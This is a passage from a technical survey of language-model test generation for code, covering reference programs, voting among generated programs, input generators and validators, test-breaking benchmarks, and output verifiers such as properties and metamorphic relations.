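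Evolution also did worse than simply calling the model three times independently. The three calls produce the same number of candidate inputs, and after the check their tests caught 6 to 19 percentage points more of the faulty programs. An experimenter who trusted one reference program would have missed most of this difference, and for the 9B model would have ranked evolution slightly ahead.

### Agreement among several accepted programs

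Requiring two accepted programs to agree removes most of the inflation. The apparent gain from evolution fell to between 3.6 and 4.3 points with two programs, and to between 1.1 and 2.4 with three. Someone with one trusted program should therefore probably look for another before doing anything more elaborate.

To find out why accepted programs disagree, Liang and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,110 inputs that this check had rejected. Two doctoral students in software engineering used the problem statement and examples to judge whether each input was legal, without knowing where it came from or what any program had done with it. Both students considered 275 inputs illegal and 18 legal, and they disagreed on the other 7. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the shares are 94.4% illegal and 3.6% legal.

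So disagreement usually means the input is illegal, but the check also throws away some good tests. For the 18 legal inputs, the students also worked out the right output. It matched the original reference program's output in 13 cases and that of another accepted program in one, and the remaining four cases were unclear. The discarded tests may also be valuable. About 28% of the rejected inputs from the independent calls were legal, compared with 2% of those from evolution, although the 28% comes from a sample of only 50.

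Accepted programs can also agree when a test is wrong, either because they share a bug that the contest's tests missed or because they all happen to treat an illegal input the same way. Few developers have three accepted programs, so the method suits benchmarks, contests, and tasks like sorting and parsing for which several established libraries exist.

### A placebo for feedback

Liang and colleagues tested whether models write better tests after seeing which of their earlier tests caught bugs, and the results were mixed. In the second and third of three rounds, the model saw its earlier inputs along with coded labels for the faulty programs each input had caught and for those still uncaught. Compared with independent calls, this feedback lowered the share of faulty programs caught on the external problems by 6.1 points for the 7B model and raised it by 2.7 points for the 9B model.

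The feedback's details about specific inputs apparently had almost no effect on either model. A placebo run kept the same prompt, number of rounds and number of catches, but shuffled which input had caught which program. It lowered the 7B model's result by 6.2 points and raised the 9B model's by 3.2. The effect came from the extra rounds, or from the rough indication of progress that the placebo preserved. The 7B model probably did worse because it handled the longer prompts poorly. Only about a quarter of its later responses were in the required format, compared with about 80% for the 9B model.

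A follow-up on 138 new problems was less clear, and a small benefit from real feedback remains possible. Real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for the 7B model, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.9, and by 0.3 points for the 9B model. When the researchers compared equal numbers of usable inputs, the 7B model's difference fell to -0.3 points. They had also lowered the minimum number of faulty programs per problem from 20 to 18 before running any model, because too few problems qualified.

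The models received only labels as feedback, without program output or error messages, so the result doesn't carry over to testers that can watch the program run. Still, if a model's tests improve over a feedback loop, that isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the feedback unless the experiment includes a control like this one.

### A vote among generated programs

A developer without a trusted program can have a model write several programs for the task, run them all on each input, and take the most common output as the expected one. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) compares this method with others.

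In *rStar-Coder*, QwQ-32B wrote the programs, normally 16 per problem. On 3,150 inputs from 64 problems with known solutions, the majority output was right 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote input-output pairs directly, only 12.7% were right. QwQ-32B reasons at length and GPT-4o doesn't, so some of the gap comes from the model rather than the voting. If fewer than 60% of the programs agreed on all the outputs for a new problem, *rStar-Coder* normally discarded the problem rather than accept the majority outputs. It kept only about 381,000 of its 1.57 million machine-written problems.

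Voting should work because each input has one correct output and many possible wrong ones, so programs that are wrong should rarely agree. If three programs were each right on 90% of inputs and their errors were independent, the majority would be right at least 97% of the time, and with five programs 99%. The measured gains from adding programs are much smaller. *X-Coder* (2026) used voting among programs written by DeepSeek's R1 model to choose the outputs for 500 contest problems. Accuracy was 94.4% with four programs, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen. Quadrupling the number of programs removed only about an eighth of the errors, so the programs must share most of the remaining errors.

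Mixing models helps more. In a separate comparison in *X-Coder*, four R1 programs reached 89.9%, while two from R1 and two from Qwen3 reached 92.6%. (It is unclear why four R1 programs did worse here than in the other experiment.) Doubling the mixed group to eight added only 0.4 points.

Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can share errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. Knight and Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that the teams' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.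 Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For groups of programs from a single model, that proportion was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt, so a tester who wants variety should try a second model before a fifth prompt.

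Expected outputs should not come from the program under test. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuET* that if the programs being judged also vote on the expected outputs, the vote adds little when most of them are right and misleads when most are wrong. They had a small Llama model write 20 programs for each of a set of easy contest problems and used tests to choose one. Choosing at random gave a correct program 34% of the time. Tests whose expected outputs the model had predicted directly raised this to 54%, but tests whose expected outputs came from running generated code raised it only to 49%.

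Han and colleagues' own method takes half of its votes from running generated programs and half from the model reasoning through pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, so that small coding mistakes can't affect the second half. With GPT-4 Turbo, on 442 problems, voting among direct predictions was right 74% of the time, voting among generated programs 76%, and the combination 81%. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the two methods still complement each other because code fails when the model writes it wrongly, while reasoning fails when the calculation is long. For a handful of short inputs, it takes little effort to use both and have a person settle any disagreements.

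## Generating test inputs with code and keeping them legal

A tester who writes out inputs directly is limited to a few short ones. An input generator can produce thousands, or a single input with a million elements. But nobody reads most of what it produces, so the tester also needs a way to check that the inputs are legal.

### Five kinds of generator

The following code for `largest_sum` combines five kinds of input:

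```python
import itertools, random

def generate_input():
    lists = [[4], [-5], [0], [2, 2], [1, 2, 1]]         # hand-picked
    for _ in range(200):                                # random
        length = random.randint(1, 10)
        top = random.choice([3, 100])
        lists.append([random.randint(-top, top) for _ in range(length)])
    for length in (1, 2, 3):                            # exhaustive
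        for values in itertools.product([-1, 0, 1], repeat=length):
            lists.append(list(values))
    lists.append([1, 5, 1, 4])                          # against a wrong shortcut
    return lists

def generate_large_input():                             # very large
    return [random.sample(range(-10**6, 10**6), 100_000)]
```

Hand-picked edge cases are cheap, and the tester knows what each one is for. They only catch mistakes that the test writer thought of.

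Random draws can catch the others, but they find the easy bugs quickly and then find few more. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested wrong programming-contest submissions with random inputs and with inputs built by a coding agent. With a single input, random generation did better (0.65 against 0.32 on a normalised scale). Later, each extra input from the agent added about six times as much as each extra random one.

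Exhaustive generation tries every input up to some small size. There are 39 lists of one to three elements with values of -1, 0 or 1, and together they trigger both bugs. Only one of them, `[1, 0, 1]`, triggers bug B, so a random sample could easily miss it. The method only works for tiny inputs, because with seven possible values there are 2,800 lists of up to four elements and about 330 million of up to ten.

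Maximum-size inputs expose programs that are too slow, run out of memory or overflow a number type. The `largest_sum` task sets no maximum, so the tester has to choose one. Size alone may not be enough, because a slow program is often slow only on certain inputs. *ShadowProbe* (2026) describes a tool in which a model proposes several generators, each taking a size *n*, and the tool keeps the one whose inputs make the measured running time grow fastest. In the code above, the large list has its own function because the brute-force verifier would never finish on it, so the tester can just time the program instead.

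The last kind of input is built to defeat a particular wrong algorithm. One tempting shortcut for `largest_sum` goes through the list once, keeping a running total that it restarts whenever a value repeats. On `[1, 5, 1, 4]` it restarts at the second 1 and returns 6, but the right answer is 10, from `[5, 1, 4]`. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a systematic way to find such inputs, in which a model first writes a varied set of faulty programs and then writes inputs aimed at each one.

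Some targeted inputs require mathematics to construct. Many contest programs compare strings by a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, so they wrongly treat two different strings with the same hash (a collision) as equal. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that breaks contest submissions and gave it a generator for such collisions. For a 32-bit hash, about 75,000 random strings give an even chance that two of them collide. The generator applied to 0.4% of submissions and broke all of them.

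Models tend to need explicit instructions to produce varied test inputs. A prompt in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) asks for one class with separate methods for edge cases, large cases, small cases and cases like the examples in the description. Each method should return a new random input on every call. The generator prompt in *Solvita* (2026) forbids hard-coding a single test and asks for inputs from several structural families.

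### Choosing lengths and ranges

Suppose a generator picks a length from 1 to 10 and then fills the list with values from -100 to 100. A value is negative with probability 100/201, so a list of length *n* is all negative, and triggers bug A, with probability (100/201)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaged over the ten lengths, this is 9.9%. The chance that at least one of 20 lists triggers the bug is

1 − (1 − 0.099)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%.

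Half of the 9.9% comes from lists with a single element. If every list had ten elements, the chance per list would be about 0.1%, and 20 lists would trigger bug A less than 2% of the time. A tester who considers longer inputs more thorough would therefore probably miss this bug.

The range matters more for bug B. In a list of three values, the bug can show only if the first and third are equal, the middle one is different, and the forbidden sum is the largest. The forbidden sum is the largest only if the first value is positive and the first two values add up to more than 0.

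| Lists of three values | From -100 to 100 | From -3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First and third equal, middle different | 0.5% | 12% |
| List triggers bug B | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| At least one of 200 lists triggers bug B | 31% | 99.9% |

A narrow range is better for finding any bug that depends on repeats or ties, but it can hide other problems, such as slow code. In a list of 100,000 values from -3 to 3, two equal neighbours turn up about every seven elements. The inner loop of `largest_sum` stops there, so the program finishes quickly and looks efficient unless the list contains only distinct values. No single range suits every bug, so the generator above mixes a narrow range with a wide one and draws the large list without repeats.

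### Why a failure on an illegal input proves nothing

A task description defines no right output for an illegal input, so a program can't be wrong on one. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for an order in which every item comes after the items it depends on. The description guarantees that the dependencies contain no cycles. If a generator produces a cycle, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash, run forever or print nonsense.

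Illegal inputs are common. Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used dataset of contest problems, and found that only 67.1% were legal. The dataset's makers had produced the tests by mutation, which means altering existing inputs without regard to the rules in the problem description. Illegal inputs also make code appear to have bugs that it doesn't have. When Xie and colleagues looked for bugs in submissions that a contest site had accepted, they dropped 1,094 suspect submissions because every input that broke them was illegal.

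Without a validator, a tester has to guess which inputs are legal. The method in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats any input that crashes the program as invalid and asks the model to repair the input. This avoids some false alarms but, as the paper acknowledges, discards every legal input that exposes a crash. The method partly compensates by declaring the program incorrect if several groups of inputs in a row yield no input that runs.

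### Writing an input validator

The better solution is a validator written from the description alone. The model lists every rule about the input, including sizes, ranges, format and structure, and turns each into a check. For `largest_sum` there are only two rules, that the list isn't empty and that it contains integers:

```python
def is_legal(nums):
    return (type(nums) is list and len(nums) > 0
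            and all(type(x) is int for x in nums))
```

A validator can be too loose or too strict. If it omits the first rule, it accepts `[]`, and correct programs may fail on that input. If the model writing the validator misreads "all different" as a rule about the whole list, the validator will reject `[1, 2, 1]` and every other input that triggers bug B. The harness would then report no failures from this bug, and its results would not show why. Being too strict is arguably worse because it hides bugs, while somebody will at least look into the false alarms caused by a loose validator.

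### CodeContests+: one agent generates, another checks

Wang and colleagues replaced the tests in CodeContests using two agents, both based on language models:

1. The generator agent reads the description, lists the rules for the input, and considers which mistakes contestants are likely to make.
2. It writes a generator program that takes settings such as the size and type of input, plus about 20 commands that run it with different settings.
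3. The validator agent reads the same description and writes a validator program.
4. The validator checks every input. If one is illegal, the validator names the broken rule and, where possible, its location, and the generator agent revises its work until every input passes.

For a task about a grid of flowers, for example, the generator could fill the grid with the smallest allowed value, the largest allowed value or random values, and place buildings in the corners, in a line or in a block. The system derives the random seed from the text of the command, so the same command always produces the same input. This is worth copying in any harness, since a developer needs the input that triggered a bug in order to fix it.

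The system tests the validators by running them on the sample inputs in the problem description. A validator that rejects a sample must be wrong. But the samples are all legal, so they can't reveal a rule that is missing from the validator, and Wang and colleagues say they had no automatic way to catch that mistake.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the new tests on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled as correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They blame this partly on illegal inputs and partly on problems with several right answers, for which the old dataset accepted only one. With 25 tests per problem, compared with about 100 in the old dataset, the new dataset had over 80% more problems whose tests accurately judged both correct and incorrect submissions. With 98 tests per problem, it had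 almost twice as many as the old dataset. Wang and colleagues also added better output verifiers, which account for some of this gain.

### AutoCode: near-legal inputs

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the validator on illegal inputs as well as legal ones. A model first writes 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

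In one of their examples, the program must find two perpendicular line segments, each at least *K* long, inside a rectangle with whole-number coordinates. A solution is guaranteed to exist, according to the description. In a 4 by 4 square, *K* = 5 is legal because the diagonals are about 5.66 long, while *K* = 6 is illegal. A validator that checks only whether *K* lies between the stated limits would accept both.

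Once it has a validator, the system runs three generators. One produces all small inputs, one produces random and extreme inputs, and one builds inputs that make inefficient programs run out of time. The system filters out illegal inputs and duplicates, then picks a final set balanced by size, structure and difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting verdicts with the official ones for 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems, half of them correct.

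| Tests | Agreement with official verdict | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

In every row, rejecting correct programs is the bigger problem, but it is doubtful that illegal inputs cause much of it. Shi and colleagues examined 2,000 problems from CodeContests+ and found that 99.7% of its tests were legal and that the tests rejected about 4% of correct programs, compared with 31.6% in the table. They copied the contest site's compilers and used improved output verifiers. The two groups used different samples, but output checks and time limits probably account for many of the correct programs rejected in the table, and therefore for some of AutoCode's lead.

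On a second set of 720 recent problems, with submissions written by language models, AutoCode agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three generators made little difference. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the exhaustive generator, to 1.6% without the random one and to 1.4% without the one for slow programs, with a margin of error of 0.2 points on each figure. At least two of the generators must have been able to expose most of the bugs in this set. Removing the step that picks the best validator raised the share of correct programs rejected only from 1.2% to 1.3%, perhaps because GPT-5, the model used in this experiment, already writes good validators on the first try.

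### CodeHacker: attacking the validator from both sides

*CodeHacker* goes further and tests the validator repeatedly. A model writes a first version, then tries to break it, given its code and the rules. It proposes an illegal input that the validator might accept, such as a list one element longer than the maximum, and a legal but unusual input that it might reject, such as one with a size of 1 or a value of 0. If either attack works, the model rewrites the validator with the misclassified inputs in its prompt. The agent starts using the validator to test programs only after a set number of attacks in a row have failed.

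For `is_legal`, the first kind of attack might use `[]`, `[1.5]` or `[True]`. `[True]` would pass a validator that used the more common `isinstance` check, because Python counts `True` as an integer. The second kind might use `[0]`, `[7, 7, 7]` or a 30-digit number.

Shi and colleagues give examples of both faults from CodeContests+. In one problem, the sizes of memory blocks are powers of two with exponents from 0 to 29, but the validator required exponents from 1 to 60, so no test could include a block of size 1. In another, the description allows at most 100,000 friendships among up to 2,000 people, but the validator used the number of possible pairs as the limit. That allowed about 2 million friendships, enough to make a correct program run out of time.

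Some rules are too hard for a model to check in code. For example, if a description guarantees that a network contains a path through every point exactly once, the validator has to check that one exists, which is a very difficult problem. Human experts wrote or repaired the tools in such cases, which made up less than 5% of the total.

Repairing the validators had little effect on CodeContests+, whose tests were nearly all legal already. On problems with several right answers, the share of wrong programs rejected fell slightly, from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs. Adding inputs aimed at particular submissions had a much larger effect, raising the share rejected from 84% to 96%. The 96% is probably too high, since the agent seems to have aimed many of its inputs at the same submissions used to calculate it.

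A model that attacks its own validator can still miss a rule it has misread, because it will misjudge which inputs are legal. Xie and colleagues therefore had a model from a different family, which had not seen the validators, write the illegal inputs, and the validators rejected them all. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) takes its labels from an online judge, the system that runs submissions on a contest site. For each problem, it collects 50 inputs that the judge accepts and 50 that it rejects. Most developers have no such judge, but they can use a second model and read a short validator themselves.

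### How well models find inputs

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured only how well models find test inputs. Both used a correct program or official solution to check whether an input worked, so the model didn't need to supply an expected output.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, which has two tasks based on 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces. In the first, the model is given only the problem description and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the share of 200 wrong submissions that fail on at least one of them. In the second, the model is also given one wrong submission and has one attempt to write an input that makes it fail.

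The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, broke 95.7% of the wrong submissions with 20 inputs, close to the 97.2% that two human experts managed on a sample of 20 problems. On the second task, the model broke 43.8% and the experts 93.3%. Writing a varied set of inputs that catches common mistakes is apparently much easier than working out what is wrong with one given program.

Seeing the program hardly seemed to help the models at all. With one input and no program, Qwen3-32B broke 50.8% of submissions, more than it did with the program in front of it, and 15 of the other 18 models showed the same pattern. The experts went from 56.2% to 93.3%. This looks like a contradiction of Prasad and colleagues, whose models found many more triggering inputs when they saw the faulty code and were told to break it. But in TestCase-Eval both prompts told the model to aim for inputs likely to make faulty programs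 fail, so that instruction may have been responsible for much of the earlier gain. (The two tasks in TestCase-Eval also used different samples of wrong submissions, so the comparison is rough.)

The prompts also told the models to write a small input directly, not code to generate one. This ruled out large inputs, and Qwen3-32B broke only 21% of the submissions that were too slow, compared with 52% of those that gave wrong answers. However, most of the problems let one input hold many small cases, so the limit of one input is less restrictive than it sounds.

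REFUTE, a benchmark from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), contains 324 wrong programs and lets models write code that prints an input to break each one. The best model broke only about 9%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 48% of such problems that the same models could solve. The programs were unusually hard to break because Sinha and colleagues had removed those that a plain random search could break. When models ran their own random search, it failed mostly because the brute-force program they wrote for comparison was wrong. With a correct program for comparison, DeepSeek V3's search broke 15% instead of 4%.

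Both sets of results are old. *CodeHacker* reports newer scores for breaking a given program, measured on submissions that an existing set of tests had wrongly accepted. Its agent could run code and refine its input up to five times.

| Experiment | Wrong programs | Best model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, 2025 | not broken by random search | about 9% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | a broad sample | 43.8% | 43.8% |
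| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | missed by existing tests | 64.8% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 23.6% |

Qwen3-32B did much worse in the last experiment than in the second, despite the extra tools and attempts, so the programs in the last experiment must have been harder to break. The 64.8% is therefore a bigger improvement than it looks. Most of the improvement comes from reasoning, since DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 23.8% with its reasoning mode off. The frontier models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and would presumably score higher.

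The newest figures on how many wrong programs a set of inputs can catch come from Xie and colleagues, who used 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 and 63 wrong programs that passed the sample tests. With 50 inputs per problem, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 made 95.2% of the programs fail, and their reproduction of the CodeContests+ method made 80.9% fail. The set contains only bugs that at least one of the compared methods had found, so these figures can be used to compare the methods but don't show what share of all bugs they would catch.

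## Checking outputs with code

A generator can produce 200 lists instantly, but writing 200 expected values by hand is tedious. Instead, the output verifier either computes the correct output for each input another way or checks conditions that every correct output must meet.

A verifier is sound if it never rejects a correct output, and complete if it rejects every wrong one. An unsound verifier causes false alarms, and an incomplete one misses bugs. Soundness alone is of little use, since a verifier that accepts every output is sound but catches no bugs. These definitions follow the usage of people who write property-based tests, which check properties on generated inputs. Barr and colleagues define the two words by what an oracle accepts, which swaps their meanings.

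### A slow brute-force solution

The first harness for `largest_sum` listed every subarray, dropped those with repeats and took the largest remaining sum. On any input small enough for it to finish, this verifier is sound and complete, so it catches bug A and bug B whenever an input triggers them. It requires only a correct slow program, which can follow the task description almost word for word.

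Brute force can't catch bugs that appear only on large inputs, because it is too slow to finish on them.

It also fails if its author makes the same mistake as the program's author. Suppose the verifier's test for repeats looks like this:

```python
if all(a != b for a, b in zip(part, part[1:])):   # neighbours only
```

This version allows the whole of `[1, 2, 1]` and accepts the buggy program's answer of 4. Worse, if a developer later fixes the program, the verifier will reject the correct answer of 3.

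### A property of the output

A property doesn't have to determine the right output. For `largest_sum`, the result can never exceed the sum of the distinct positive values in the list, because an allowed subarray uses each value at most once and negative values only lower the sum. As code, this is a single line:

```python
assert output <= sum(x for x in set(nums) if x > 0)
```

On `[1, 2, 1]` the limit is 3, so the check rejects the buggy program's output of 4. `[-5, -3]` has no positive values, and its limit is 0. The buggy program returns 0, which is not above the limit, so the check misses bug A.

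The property also misses some cases of bug B. On lists of up to four elements, it happens to catch the bug whenever an input triggers it. But on `[2, 1, 2, -9, 3]`, the program returns 5 instead of 3, and the property misses the error because 5 is within the limit of 6.

A stronger property is that some allowed subarray must have exactly the returned sum. This rejects 4 for `[1, 2, 1]` and 0 for `[-5, -3]`, but it can miss answers that are too small. For `[1, 5, 1, 4]`, the one-pass shortcut from the section on generators returns 6, which is the sum of `[1, 5]`, but `[5, 1, 4]` adds up to 10. Also checking that no allowed subarray has a larger sum would catch these errors, but the verifier would then be brute force again. Without that check, the verifier is still useful because it runs in a fraction of a second on a list of 100,000 elements.

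### A relation between two runs

Some checks test whether the program's outputs on two related inputs follow a known rule, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. For example, sin(π − *x*) must equal sin(*x*), and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either.

Reversing a list reverses its subarrays but doesn't change their sums, so `largest_sum` must return the same answer for both lists. A test for this misses bugs A and B, because the buggy program also returns the same answer for both. It catches the shortcut, which returns 6 for `[1, 5, 1, 4]` and 10 for the reversed list.

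Another relation comes from subtracting 1 from every element. Each allowed subarray then loses as much as it has elements, which is at least 1 and at most the number of different values in the list. The answer must fall by an amount in the same range:

```python
def check_shift(nums):
    drop = largest_sum(nums) - largest_sum([x - 1 for x in nums])
    assert 1 <= drop <= len(set(nums))
```

For `[-5, -3]` the buggy program returns 0 both times, so the drop is 0 and the check fails. For `[1, 2, 1]` the answer falls from 4 to 1, a drop of 3 in a list with only two different values. The relation catches both bugs without any code that solves the task. However, checking it requires running the program twice, so it doesn't fit a harness whose verifier receives only one input and one output.

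| Check | 4 for `[1, 2, 1]` | 0 for `[-5, -3]` | 6 for `[1, 5, 1, 4]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | caught | caught | caught |
| At most the sum of distinct positive values | caught | missed | missed |
| Some allowed subarray has this sum | caught | caught | missed |
| Same answer for the reversed list | missed | missed | caught |
| Subtracting 1 lowers the answer by the right amount | caught | caught | missed |

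All five checks are sound, so a tester can run them together without adding false alarms.

### A second implementation

In differential testing, a tester runs two programs that should agree and looks into any difference. The second program can be a library, an older version, or a different part of the same software. In an experiment by Naziri and colleagues, a model checked a PostgreSQL function that returns the *n*th value in a range of rows. The test used another function to list all the values in the same range, then compared the *n*th entry with the first function's result. On one input with tied rows, the first function returned nothing, although the list had an *n*th entry.

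Differential testing requires only knowing what counts as a legal input, and it works on inputs far too large for brute force. It misses any bug that both programs share. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* ranks references by how independent they are. A separately developed reference program ranks highest, followed by a comparison among existing implementations, and then by agreement among several programs written by one model. The ranking is based on a conceptual argument, not measurements, but the evidence on shared errors fits it well.

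Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement between generated programs proves. Suppose that a program sampled from the model is wrong on a random input with probability *E*. If two such programs give different outputs, at least one of them must be wrong, so

P(the two programs disagree) ≤ 2*E*.

Any disagreement therefore shows that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, *E* can be 100% even though the programs never disagree.

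In experiments with 16 models and ten programs per task, disagreement exposed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors (69% on one set of tasks and 66% on the other). Sampling fifty programs instead of ten raised the share by only 8 percentage points. There were no false alarms, as the inequality guarantees, but the guarantee assumes that each input has a single right output. A developer also can't tell from a disagreement which of the two programs is wrong.

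### Tasks with several right answers

When a task allows several outputs, the verifier has to take the output apart and check each requirement. For the version of the task that asks for the subarray itself, it could look like this:

```python
def check_subarray(nums, output):
    n = len(output)
    assert n > 0
    assert any(nums[i:i + n] == output for i in range(len(nums)))
    assert len(set(output)) == n
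    assert sum(output) == best_sum(nums)       # brute force
```

For `[1, 2, 1]`, this checker accepts both `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]`. Each line checks one requirement of the task, so all of them are needed. Without the second assertion, for example, a program could pass even if it returned values that are not next to each other in the list.

The last line still needs a reference because the task asks for the best subarray, not just an allowed one. Other tasks, such as ordering items by their dependencies, need no reference. The checker only has to confirm that every item appears once and comes after the items it depends on. This is much easier than solving the task, and the checker works on large inputs too.

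### When the reference repeats the program's mistake

The main danger of using a model-written brute-force solution as a reference is that the model may misread the task in the same way as the author of the program under test. Both programs then give the same wrong outputs, so no test failure reveals the mistake. A coding slip in the reference, such as a loop that ends one element early, does less damage because it will probably make the two programs disagree on some input, and whoever looks into the failure will find the slip.

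Using a different algorithm doesn't prevent this. Brute force and a fast one-pass solution have almost no code in common, but both depend on what their authors think "all different" means. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs that five agent systems wrote in Pascal, Python or Rust. Shared failures still occurred across both agents and languages, and they came from a small number of recurring bugs. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

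Hiding the program and using a second model help here, as they do for expected outputs. Before relying on the reference, a tester can also run it on any examples in the task description. An example with repeated values, such as `[1, 2, 1]` with the answer 3, would expose a misreading that an example without repeats would not.

Having a person read the verifier is also sensible, but may not be enough. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that developers are poor at judging whether a model-written condition on a function's output is correct, and are overconfident in their judgments. A developer may do better with a concrete case. Most people would notice that a verifier is wrong if it accepts 4 for `[1, 2, 1]`, even if they had missed the faulty line when reading the code.

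### TrickCatcher: ignoring the outputs that agree

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, built a tool called TrickCatcher around the problem of shared mistakes. (They are a different group from the one behind *HarnessLLM*.) It looks for bugs in programs that already pass their existing tests:

1. A model reads the task description and the program, and repairs any bug it finds. The tool repeats this to get up to ten variants, then drops those that fail the existing tests.
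2. The model writes an input generator from the description.
3. The tool runs the program and the variants on each input. If all the outputs agree, it discards the input. Otherwise, it considers only the outputs that differ from the program's, and takes the most common of these as the expected output.

In one TrickCatcher example, the task is to decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty program checks only whether they add up to 17. It passes all four existing tests but wrongly answers "yes" for 5, 4 and 8. If three of five variants kept the faulty check, a majority vote would confirm the wrong answer, but TrickCatcher would choose "no".

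Liu, Chen and colleagues compared this with a method that takes a majority vote among programs written from the description alone. Both methods used GPT-3.5 with ten programs per task. In the table, precision is the share of failing tests that reveal a real bug, and recall is roughly the share of inputs for which the tool produced such a test.

| Faulty programs | TrickCatcher: precision, recall | Majority vote: precision, recall |
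|---|---|---|
| Human-written C++ | 70%, 29% | 61%, 16% |
| Human-written Python | 78%, 29% | 70%, 23% |
| AI-written Python | 83%, 37% | 90%, 22% |

When the researchers simply asked the model for input-output pairs that reveal the bug, precision was below 9% and recall below 4%.

TrickCatcher's lead comes only partly from its rule for choosing outputs. On the C++ programs, the new rule alone raised precision from 48% to 59% and recall from 16% to 22%. In the majority-vote method, the model wrote the inputs directly, and many were illegal. In a separate comparison, switching to an input generator raised precision from 47% to 70%. Showing the model the program when it wrote the variants had a smaller effect, raising recall from 26% to 29% but lowering precision from 76% to 70%.

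The rule also raises false alarms when the program under test is correct, because any variant that disagrees with it must then be wrong. Out of 100 inputs to a correct program, TrickCatcher raised an average of 2.6 false alarms with two variants and 5.0 with ten. With the majority vote, adding programs reduced the false alarms caused by wrong expected outputs from 14.0 to 1.7. (Illegal inputs caused another 26 or 27 in each case.) So the rule makes sense for a program that probably has a bug, while a majority vote with legal inputs is likely better for one that is probably correct.

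GPT-3.5 is an old model. On the AI-written programs, DeepSeek V3 had a precision of about 90% and a recall of 44%. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that its tests beat an adapted TrickCatcher on both measures, but the adaptation used a correct solution as the program under test, which is the situation where TrickCatcher's rule works worst.

A variant that is faulty on some inputs can still supply the right output for a test that reveals a bug. Among the variants that supplied the right output for at least one such test, 23% of those for the human-written programs and 15% of those for the AI-written ones were faulty on some other input.

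### Early model-written properties were often false or weak

Properties avoid the need for a reference program, but someone has to think of them, and few programmers do. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* that only 222 of 180,000 Python packages listed Hypothesis, the main Python tool for such tests, as a dependency. They asked whether models could write the tests from a library's documentation instead.

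In one study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote tests for 40 functions from ten Python libraries. The best method was to have GPT-4 list up to five properties of a function and then write a separate test for each. The researchers ran each test 1,000 times. About 42% of the tests ran without errors and never failed an assertion, compared with 25% when GPT-4 wrote one test for everything. They generally counted a failed assertion as the test's fault and not the library's, which is reasonable for mature libraries but would also count a test that found a real bug as unsound.

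They also labelled 219 of the assertions by hand and judged 79% to be sound. Many of the false ones were nearly true. One test asserted that a graph without cycles has fewer edges than nodes, which holds for undirected graphs but not directed ones. Another had the wrong ISO calendar year, but only for some dates around New Year. A false property like this can pass many runs before it causes a false alarm.

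To measure completeness, Vikram and colleagues had GPT-4 write altered versions of each function that each broke one documented property, for example by reversing the order of the output. The best method produced a sound test that caught a violation for only 20.5% of 200 documented properties, partly because the assertions were weak. Even the sound tests caught only 44% to 80% of the altered versions they ran against, depending on the model and prompt.

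### Agentic-PBT: letting an agent look for properties

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the job to a coding agent, which could read the source code and run its own tests. Their prompt, known as Agentic-PBT, suggests kinds of property to look for:

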